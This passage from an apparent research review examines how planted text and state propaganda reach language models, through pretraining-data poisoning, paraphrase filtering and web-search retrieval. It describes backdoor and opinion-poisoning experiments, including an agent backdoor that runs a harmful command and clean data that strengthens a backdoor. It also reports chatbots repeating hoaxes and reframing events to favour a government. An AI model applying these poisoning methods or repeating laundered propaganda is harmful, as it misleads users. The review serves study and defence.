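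### Why advertisements fail and fluent claims survive

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements doesn't get planted text into Common Crawl's archive, although anyone can pay to put them on other people's pages. When someone opens a page, scripts in the browser auction each advertising slot and load the winner's advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it and never runs the scripts. Among more than a million advertising slots in its archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

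Some other crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held the advertisement in a separate frame, which browsers seal off from the rest of the page for security. Only 5.6% put any text on the page itself, and that text was suggested search topics from Google or stray code. The researchers studied only automated advertising and left out sponsored articles, which are ordinary page text that publishers place among their own articles.

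Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which may be another obstacle for planted text that gets through filtering. Graf and colleagues tested this step on the four attacks from the 2024 study. They planted each kind of poison in at least 250 documents and had a model paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
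|---|---|
| A claim that one product or company is better than another | 65.3% |
| The trigger for a backdoor on harmful requests | 6.7% |
| Random characters, for the gibberish backdoor | 1.2% |
| A word-for-word repetition of the question | 1.0% |

A model that paraphrases well keeps the meaning of a text and drops whatever looks like an error. It therefore drops random characters, which have no meaning, but keeps a fluent claim that looks like part of the article. This makes the gibberish backdoor one of the easiest attacks to remove, although it needs the least planted text. Planted opinions need more text but are harder to remove.

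### What the planted comments did to models

For the training experiment, Graf and colleagues wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text that contained 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% poison. They then post-trained each model on clean example dialogues.

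The test compared the probabilities a model assigned to two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. The score is how often the model gave the higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's company, on questions that hadn't appeared in training. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added.

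| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.001% | After post-training, 0.01% | After post-training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
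| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At 0.1% poison, every base model shifted by about 19 to 21 points. Post-training removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15%, or 2.6 points, in the largest. A hundred times as much poison made almost no difference to the largest model after post-training, so some of the remaining 2.6 points may be noise.

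The format of the poisoned text also mattered. The results above come from texts that imitate a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed all the dialogue labels, so that the text looked like an ordinary comment, the base models shifted about as much as before. But the attack had no visible effect on the largest model after post-training, the most realistic case tested, which scored 0.3 points below the clean model.

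The figures for the base models also help show whether the amount of planted text or its share matters more. All models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% on about 280,000. The shares differ by a factor of ten, but the shifts were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points. Another such pair matches less well, with shifts of 16.0 and 11.2 points from roughly 600,000 and 520,000 tokens. For base models, the absolute amount may matter more than the share for opinions too, perhaps because few web pages compare these companies in this way.

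That assumption allows a rough estimate of how many comments it would take to shift a model's opinion. The 520,000 tokens that moved the largest base model by 11.2 points correspond to about 10,000 comments of average length. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting them into the corpus would take about 8 million attempts. Only 2.3 points of the shift remained after post-training.

These opinions were also easy to plant, because the clean models had almost no preference to overcome. Replacing a fact that a model has already learned seems to take much more planted text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further pretrained existing models on a mixture of true and false versions of the same facts. When at least half of this material was false, more than 55% of the models' answers changed from right to wrong, though overall performance hardly suffered.

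### Do larger models resist planted text better?

The table suggests that larger models lose planted opinions more thoroughly in post-training. If the trend continued, a propagandist who relied on comments could expect to have very little effect on a commercial model, which is far larger than 1.3 billion parameters. But the trend rests on five small models and a single post-training recipe, which didn't include training on preferences between answers. Zhang and colleagues included preference training, and their belief manipulation still had a measurable effect in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their poison made up 0.1% of the corpus and always took the form of a dialogue, and they used different post-training data. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

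Backdoors can behave in the opposite way. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one that made an AI agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. It survived three stages of clean post-training and worked better in larger models. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts, and the largest (4 billion) did so on 93%. With less poison, the attack was much weaker but did not disappear.

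The difference may arise because post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which give a model practice in balanced comparisons, but never includes the trigger. This can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor for harmful requests in the 2024 study did fade. Those models may have been too weak to learn it properly.

Size doesn't protect against general damage either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that larger models were more sensitive to random corruption of part of the training text.

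The experiment by Graf and colleagues does not answer the questions that matter most for propaganda. It concerns companies, and a model's training data contains far more text about a war or an election than about the relative merits of Citroen and Renault. It also measures which of two prepared answers a model assigns a higher probability, rather than what the model would write. In the experiments on hostile ratings described earlier, planted claims often showed up in multiple-choice tests but almost never in open answers. A shift of a few points in such a score might be invisible to users, or it might change which of two similar products a model recommends to millions of people.

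### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Adding clean data can make poison more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction. The model trained on the mixture answered 72% of questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

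The effect also appeared in an experiment without such hidden signals. In the poisoned examples, the requests again included the name Michael, and the answers were bird names that fell out of use after the 19th century. Adding examples that gave other users modern bird names raised the share of answers to Michael that sounded like the 19th century from 8% to 72%.

The researchers explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German, and it attributes most of the effect to the task. Since the test questions are about other things, nothing shows. Clean examples of the same task without German rule the task out and leave only the name. In the model, the strength of the backdoor is

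*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training holds on to the model's original behaviour. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, *L* is 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone. It rises to 76% with 100,000 clean lists of the same kind, and it stays at 3% if the clean data is unrelated.

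When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the model gave no German answers, and such data had no effect in the bird experiment either. A test with examples of cheating on tasks was a partial exception. The poison alone led to misaligned answers in 6.7% of cases. Clean data of the same kind raised this to 15.7%, and one general instruction dataset raised it to 9.7%.

A developer could therefore test a suspicious batch of data by itself, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoor after mixing it with other data. The finding matters less for planted opinions, because the effect depends on a trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the prompts, the German answers disappeared.

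It is also unclear whether anything similar happens in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned only two small language models and an image classifier. They found that extra clean data weakens the backdoor again once there is, on average, less than one poisoned example in each batch of training data the model processes at once. A few hundred planted pages in a web-sized corpus would usually be spread more thinly than that.

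## Has state propaganda already changed what models say?

State propaganda has probably already changed what models say, at least when people ask about a government in a language whose media that government controls. The best evidence concerns China, and it points to ordinary state news written for human readers as the source, rather than a campaign aimed at AI systems. The size of the effect is unknown because researchers have no commercial model trained without state media to compare with existing ones.

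Most of the evidence comes from six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, a paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues published in Nature in May 2026. They study state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. They mostly avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to discredit media they oppose.

### How much state text is in the training data

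Waight and colleagues compared two collections of Chinese state-coordinated text with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl. The first collection holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. Both party and commercial papers printed these articles. The second holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

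The researchers counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. To check the threshold, they showed matched pairs to two research assistants. Even among the weakest matches, one assistant judged that 86% of pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

By this measure, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched state-coordinated text. The match rate was about the same for pages about football or the weather, but it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% for pages that mention political leaders and institutions, depending on the keyword. A corpus can therefore have a low contamination rate overall but a high one on the topics a government cares about most.

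The researchers also report that matching documents are 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair, because they identified state text by its wording and Wikipedia pages by their web address. When they matched Wikipedia by wording too, the state text was about 12 times as common.

Most matching pages share only some passages with state articles, and these can be standard official phrases. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so someone who looked only for state outlets would miss most of this text. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a service for reading fiction.

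*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state media websites in the open corpora FineWeb and FineWeb-2. Its definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State outlets supplied only 0.2% of Chinese-language pages and 1.0% of Russian-language pages, but a much larger share in some smaller languages. The last column of the table multiplies the other two.

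| Language | Pages from state media | Share of these from government-controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but government-controlled outlets' share of those state media pages had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise after 2024 mainly to publishers, most of them independent, that blocked crawlers. Part of the increase comes from applying each outlet's 2025 rating to every year. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

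Waight and colleagues see an economic reason for the imbalance. State outlets don't depend on subscriptions, so they often leave their articles free to read, while newspapers such as the New York Times are suing to keep theirs out of AI training.

### Remembering a text and agreeing with it

Companies could have filtered out state text before training, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in commercial models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and compared its continuation with the real ending. GPT and Claude models came close to the real ending for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. The rate was at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

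This wording was evidently in the models' training data, but many of the phrases are slogans, such as calls to strengthen the "Four Confidences". A model could have learned them from a scripted article, a company's website or a critic quoting the party. To look for traces of the articles themselves, the researchers also tested random three-sentence passages from widely reprinted articles, and models could reproduce some of these too.

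The team has since repeated the phrase test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, newer and larger models memorise more. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, but changes to the test may exaggerate the increase. The team explicitly instructed the new models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers are more likely to contain one.

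The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) ran a similar test with Russian and Chinese material in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023. When given the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The article promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl saved it at least 17 times that year.

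A model that can recite an article won't necessarily present its claims as true, because it may also have learned from other pages that the laboratory story is false. The researchers would have had to ask an assistant built on the model about the laboratories to find out what it would tell users.

DFRLab also tracked the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that it believes almost certainly aims to influence language models. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. All but a few of these are too recent for Llama 3.1, so the test cannot show whether any model learned from them. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. The evidence shows only that developers who use the archive have access to the pages. The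 pages still have to pass the developers' filters, and post-training may remove much of their effect, as the experiments on planted comments suggest.

Other campaigns left fewer traces. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a news site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the site's articles. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for one model with 6 billion parameters.

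Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media under other names, failed to get its articles into Common Crawl for the same technical reason as advertisements. Scripts load the articles' text, so Common Crawl saved the pages without it. Press releases on the same sites load normally, and Llama reproduced one almost word for word, in which a Chinese state broadcaster announced its documentary about the Iraq War.

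### Does training on state media change the answers?

To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a model whose training data had included very little Chinese. They trained one version on government-scripted news and another on unscripted news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. They trained a third on other Chinese web pages. They saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents and gave all the copies the same post-training in English.

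They then asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. After 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so.

Training on scripted articles could change a model's answers a great deal. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy". The version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages still answered that China is an autocracy.

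Because the two sets of news articles covered similar topics, the difference in their effects suggests that the script itself matters. But the experiment can't show how strongly the same articles affect a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on them at the very end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, and with little other Chinese text to balance them. A commercial model is trained on state media mixed in with trillions of other tokens. The English post-training may also have corrected answers in Chinese less than it would have corrected answers in English.

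The effect was strongest in Chinese. Among other languages, it was largest in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, whose writing shares some tokens with Chinese, but English answers changed too. This pattern let the researchers look for the same influence in models whose training data they couldn't see. If state media had affected those models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

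### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages and had nine research assistants compare the answers. They translated one answer of each pair so that both appeared in the same language, and didn't tell the assistants which language each answer was originally in. For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce.

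The researchers extended the comparison to other models and countries, using a language model as the judge. On questions about China, the judge rated the answer more favourable when the question was asked in Chinese in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. For several models, answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

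Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people actually ask, so the team repeated the test with 822 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The result was the same. Real users can therefore encounter the difference, though this doesn't show that it changes their opinions. In a sample of political requests from the ChatGPT collection, half were for a piece of writing such as a school essay, so some of these answers probably reach people who never used the chatbot.

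The difference persists in newer models. *Model Audit*, another page on the companion website, covers nine, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For all nine, answers about Chinese leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese. The exact figures aren't comparable with the original ones, because the new audit uses a panel of six models as judges and leaves out questions a model refused to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%.

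DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between languages, with the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. The original paper compared an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, directly with GPT-4o and found R1's answers more favourable to China on 99% of questions. A small gap between languages therefore doesn't show that a model is balanced. A government that regulates a developer may also have much more influence on a model than one whose news articles merely end up in the training data.

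### Beyond China

If state control of the media is responsible, other countries with controlled media should show the same pattern. Waight and colleagues tested this on 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers, so that one government's media policy could plausibly shape much of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, both in English and in the country's main language.

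The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured the government compared with their English answers. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical of the government. The companion site's *Cross-National Audit* reports the same overall relationship for the newer models.

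A correlation across 37 countries can't prove that press control causes the difference, since countries without a free press also differ from free ones in wealth, political culture and how much people write online. But two checks make some other explanations less likely. Questions about the United States and China didn't produce the same pattern, so the languages of less free countries don't just produce more favorable answers about every country. Comparing the national languages with Spanish or Chinese instead of English also gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

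The researchers expect an institution to influence models most if it publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in the training data and mostly confined to one country. The text need not be false. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way.

### What else could explain the difference

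People who write in Chinese may sincerely think better of China's government than people who write in English. This could explain the language gap, and some of the pattern across countries if public opinion is friendlier to governments where the press is less free. It could also explain part of the Llama experiment, where ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favourable. It doesn't easily explain why scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on the same topics.

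People's opinions are also hard to separate from the effects of state control. Chinese censors remove criticism, and people form their views partly from the news they read, so the Chinese web doesn't show what its users would have written without state control. Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of media control, so their broader claim that this control affects models is easier to defend than the narrower claim that scripted articles affect them.

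Translation is a less convincing explanation. If translating an answer made it sound kinder, the same effect should have appeared for other subjects. The researchers also translated in both directions and averaged the language-model judges' results. Translation could still change the tone of some political terms, which would affect questions about China more than others.

Post-training is harder to rule out. If a company trained its model to discuss governments critically, but did most of this work in English, the English answers would become more critical while the Chinese ones stayed closer to the base model. A gap would then open even without any state media in the corpus. The audits measure only the difference between two answers, so they can't show which one changed or which is more accurate. But if post-training made only the English answers more critical, and did so equally for every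 country, the gap wouldn't be larger for countries with less press freedom.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that each of its studies has other possible explanations and that none alone could definitively prove its claim. Its case rests on four findings. State media text is in an open corpus, commercial models have memorized phrases from it, training on it changes a model in the predicted direction, and commercial models' answers differ between languages as the training experiment would suggest. Together, they make it likely that state control of the media has some effect, but none of them measures how much of the difference between languages comes from state media and how much from sincere opinion.

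### Ukraine in 112 languages

Russia's war against Ukraine provides another test, because both governments promote their own accounts of it abroad. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. The balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average for the pro-Ukrainian ones, so a model that scored these at 20 and 80 would have a balance of −60.

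The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, most strongly in Ukrainian (a balance of −70.5), followed by Swedish (−53.9), Russian (−45.0) and Mandarin (−42.7). Chupilkin assigned the scores to countries by official language. Countries with less pro-Ukrainian scores tended to have more favourable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give less aid to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

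Chupilkin suggests information warfare as one explanation but didn't trace any of the answers to training data. The link with public opinion would also be expected if models had picked up the sincere views of each language's speakers. The amount of propaganda alone doesn't explain the results either. Russian state media publish more in Russian than in Mandarin, yet the answers in Russian were slightly more pro-Ukrainian than those in Mandarin. This may be partly because Russian text online includes work by exiled journalists and Ukrainians.

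The least pro-Ukrainian score, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin notes Russia's military presence there, but models have little Sango text to learn from and may simply give less definite answers in it. Translation and checking were automated, and no independent speakers confirmed that the statements meant the same thing in every language.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin than in English. However, some of the chatbots search the web and may have found the claims there.

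### From refusing to reframing

The language difference also appears when models describe pictures. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested seven Chinese models and two others on politically sensitive images and subjects. They looked for answers that promoted the Chinese government's account, such as calling a column of tanks in Beijing a "military parade".

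Such answers made up 16.0% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of responses to English ones. For the two models from outside China, the figures were 6.4% and 1.6%. Their developers had no obvious reason to train them to favour Beijing, so the result suggests that the training text matters, whether it reflects propaganda or opinion. The models from China had higher rates in both languages, and they differed from the other two much more on sensitive images than on harmless ones. This pattern is consistent with deliberate post-training under Chinese rules, although Yang and colleagues didn't examine how the companies trained their models.

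When the researchers named a subject in text instead of showing a picture of it, the share of answers that favoured the government's account rose from 9.8% to 36.5%. Much of this behaviour evidently comes from what the models have learned about the subject, and a picture triggers it only if the model recognises the subject.

Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers that promoted the government's account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, which is far too little to account for the rise. Longer answers may explain some of it, since the typical answer grew from about 200 characters to 800, leaving more room for slanted remarks. Differences in the models' size and design may also contribute. The percentages depend on who judges the answers, because the human experts often disagreed about what counts as promoting the official account. Both language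 models used as judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts had identified.

Users can see a refusal and look for the answer elsewhere, but they get no sign that anything is missing when a fluent answer calls a detention centre a "vocational training center".

### How a model hides where a message came from

Readers of an article on a state news agency's website know who published it and can allow for the agency's interests. A chatbot may give them the same claims in its own words without mentioning the agency, which Waight and colleagues call laundering. Co-author Brandon Stewart says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

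State propaganda can lose its attribution before a model is trained on it. A government script may appear in a commercial newspaper, then on a company's website, and then in a web crawl that records only the company's address. The model can't name the original author if no page in its training data does. Some developers label each page with its web address during training, but here the label would point to the company instead of the government.

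Training then removes more of the context. An answer from the model's weights about China's political system may draw on thousands of pages and usually has no identifiable source, whereas retrieval can provide a link to a particular page. A model could still warn users that much of what is published about a topic comes from one government, but only if it has learned this.

The paper reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models through training data. It predicts that governments will try in future if they aren't doing so already, and the Pravda network may be an early attempt.

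## Do chatbots that search the web repeat propaganda and hoaxes?

Chatbots that search the web usually reject false claims about well-reported events, but they often repeat propaganda on topics that few other sources cover. Estimates of how often they repeat propaganda range from 5% of answers to about 70%, mainly because researchers asked different kinds of questions and counted different things as failures.

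### From question to answer

A chatbot with web access adds text from a few search results to the prompt before it answers. A propagandist can change the answer only if their pages rank high enough to be added to the prompt and the model relies on them despite the other pages and its training.

In laboratory tests, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that planting five coordinated documents in the collection a model searches before it answers was usually enough to produce the attacker's answer. *RAG Security*, by researchers at Lawrence Technological University, notes that a model tends to override planted text when its training strongly favours the truth. The same researchers have also built an attack that weakens this tendency by discrediting the correct answer within the planted text.

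The open web is harder to manipulate than a laboratory collection, because planted pages compete with all the other pages on the subject. The risk also depends on which assistant does the searching. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four assistants on 100 claims from five topics that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable sources more often on sensitive topics.

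### Topics that only propagandists cover

Chatbots from You.com and Meta repeated as fact a Russian hoax about a Danish pilot. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on January 17, 2025, Russian state media claimed that the strike had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot training Ukrainian forces. The Danish military denied having any such instructor. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) explains that searches for the name had previously led only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States, so anyone who searched for the pilot found the hoax.

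Whoever made up the pilot also created a data void, because reporters had no reason to write about a man who didn't exist, at least until the story spread. A false report of an event can also create one. No newspaper reports that Russia has failed to capture a particular village, so when Russia's defence ministry announced the capture of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region, only Russian state-aligned sites covered it. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, says the capture never happened. When the researchers asked Mistral Large about it, the model answered, "Yes, as of August 2026, Russia has taken control of the village".

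Jokes can also fill gaps in search results. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, no reliable page could supply one, so the "MechaHitler" jokes were the best match.

Chatbots do much better on topics that reliable sources have covered widely. Sadeghi, NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, reports that all the leading chatbots except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia for the massacre in Bucha, which news outlets around the world had covered. In a working paper described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools gave inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

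Some voids exist in only one language, and a chatbot can sometimes get around them. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only debunking was in Turkish. An AI tool found the debunking and summarised it for him in English.

The evidence is mixed on how much the user's language matters. NewsGuard found that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and Sadeghi points to outside tests in which they were especially likely to cite Russian propaganda in Gaelic and the Nordic languages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, reports that 12 of 60 answers in each of Spanish and Italian cited sources tied to the Russian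 state, compared with 9 of 60 in each of French and German. All five languages have a large press, so this result doesn't rule out a problem in Gaelic.

### Questions with a false premise

In early 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. He hadn't, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots explained the ban as if it were real, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). One suggested that Zelensky was reacting to critical posts.

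A question that asks why a false claim is true causes two problems. The search query contains the claim, so pages that repeat it match the query better than pages about what really happened. The user also asks for a reason, and a chatbot trained to be helpful will look for one. A good answer has to start by saying that the claim is false.

Chatbots that search the web can correct false claims when the search returns useful information. When NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots in July 2026 why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six corrected the false premise.

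ISD measured how a question's wording affects the sources that chatbots cite. Its researchers wrote three questions on each of five topics related to the war. On refugees, the neutral question asked how European states support Ukrainians, and the biased one asked whether refugees were taking resources from their host countries. In the question ISD calls malicious, a supposed journalist demanded sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because a chatbot that looks for sources about refugees plotting attacks will find little outside Russian media.

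Web access has also made chatbots more willing to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and 0% a year later. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard classifies every response as a refusal, a repetition of the false claim or a debunk, so the share of debunks must also have risen, from 51% to 65%.

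### One source that looks like many

The Pravda network, whose pages DFRLab found in Common Crawl, writes almost nothing of its own. According to NewsGuard, it republishes material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials on about 150 domains in dozens of languages. Some domains are named after Ukrainian cities, and others have names like NATO.News-Pravda.com. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign interference, traced its administration to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea and found that it uses search engine optimisation to rank its pages higher in search results.

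Readers who saw the same story on five of these sites might notice the identical wording and layout, but a model receives five extracts from different addresses, and the prompt may not show that they share an owner. The sites are also cited on Wikipedia, where DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to them on 1,672 pages in 44 languages, nearly half of them in Russian. Someone who checked a chatbot's answer on Wikipedia might end up at the same source.

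Chatbots can also cite Russian state media that appears on other websites. In the ISD tests, researchers asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, and it cited an English article on an Azerbaijani website. The Russian state broadcaster RT had written the article, and the EU bans RT from distributing it. ChatGPT listed the article next to reliable sources.

In *GEO for Geopolitics*, a study from the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine examined how AI models handle claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded this supposed human rights group. Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that the models cited the foundation's content through 437 different links. He calls this "synthetic laundering" because repeating the content across many sites makes one source look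 like many.

Propaganda is harder to filter out when copies of it appear on other sites. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. When NewsGuard repeated its tests that May, some chatbots no longer cited Pravda domains but still repeated the stories, citing other Russian propaganda sites instead.

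### What makes a page convincing to a model

When pages disagree, a model has to favour one of them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models real web pages with conflicting answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and edited the pages to see which changes affected the models' answers. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and mostly ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

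This makes things easier for propagandists, who can write a page to answer exactly one question. It also helps explain the results on false premises, since the most relevant page for "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" is one written as if he had banned it.

Miller also argues that models wrongly treat the style of the foundation's pages as a sign of authority. The pages are full of statistics and invented chains of attribution, and they contain few hedges. His evidence shows that the pages have these features and that models cite the pages, but not that the features cause the citations. The models might have cited the same claims in plainer prose, especially if nobody else had written about them. Testing this would require editing the pages and asking the models again, which is the method Wan and colleagues used.

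Newer chatbots sometimes assess who is behind a claim. When NPR asked how many people in Taiwan had signed an online petition for the president's resignation, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In the GDI tests, Claude Sonnet 5 read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral Large did, but it based its answers on fewer of them and warned users more often.

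Chatbots that search the web don't reliably debunk false claims. In the NPR tests, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a false claim than in successful ones. The sources may have misled it, or the failures may have been on topics where there was little else to cite. Caulfield recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, and says the second answer is usually better. If he is right, chatbots sometimes fail even when they could have judged the sources correctly.

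### Seven audits

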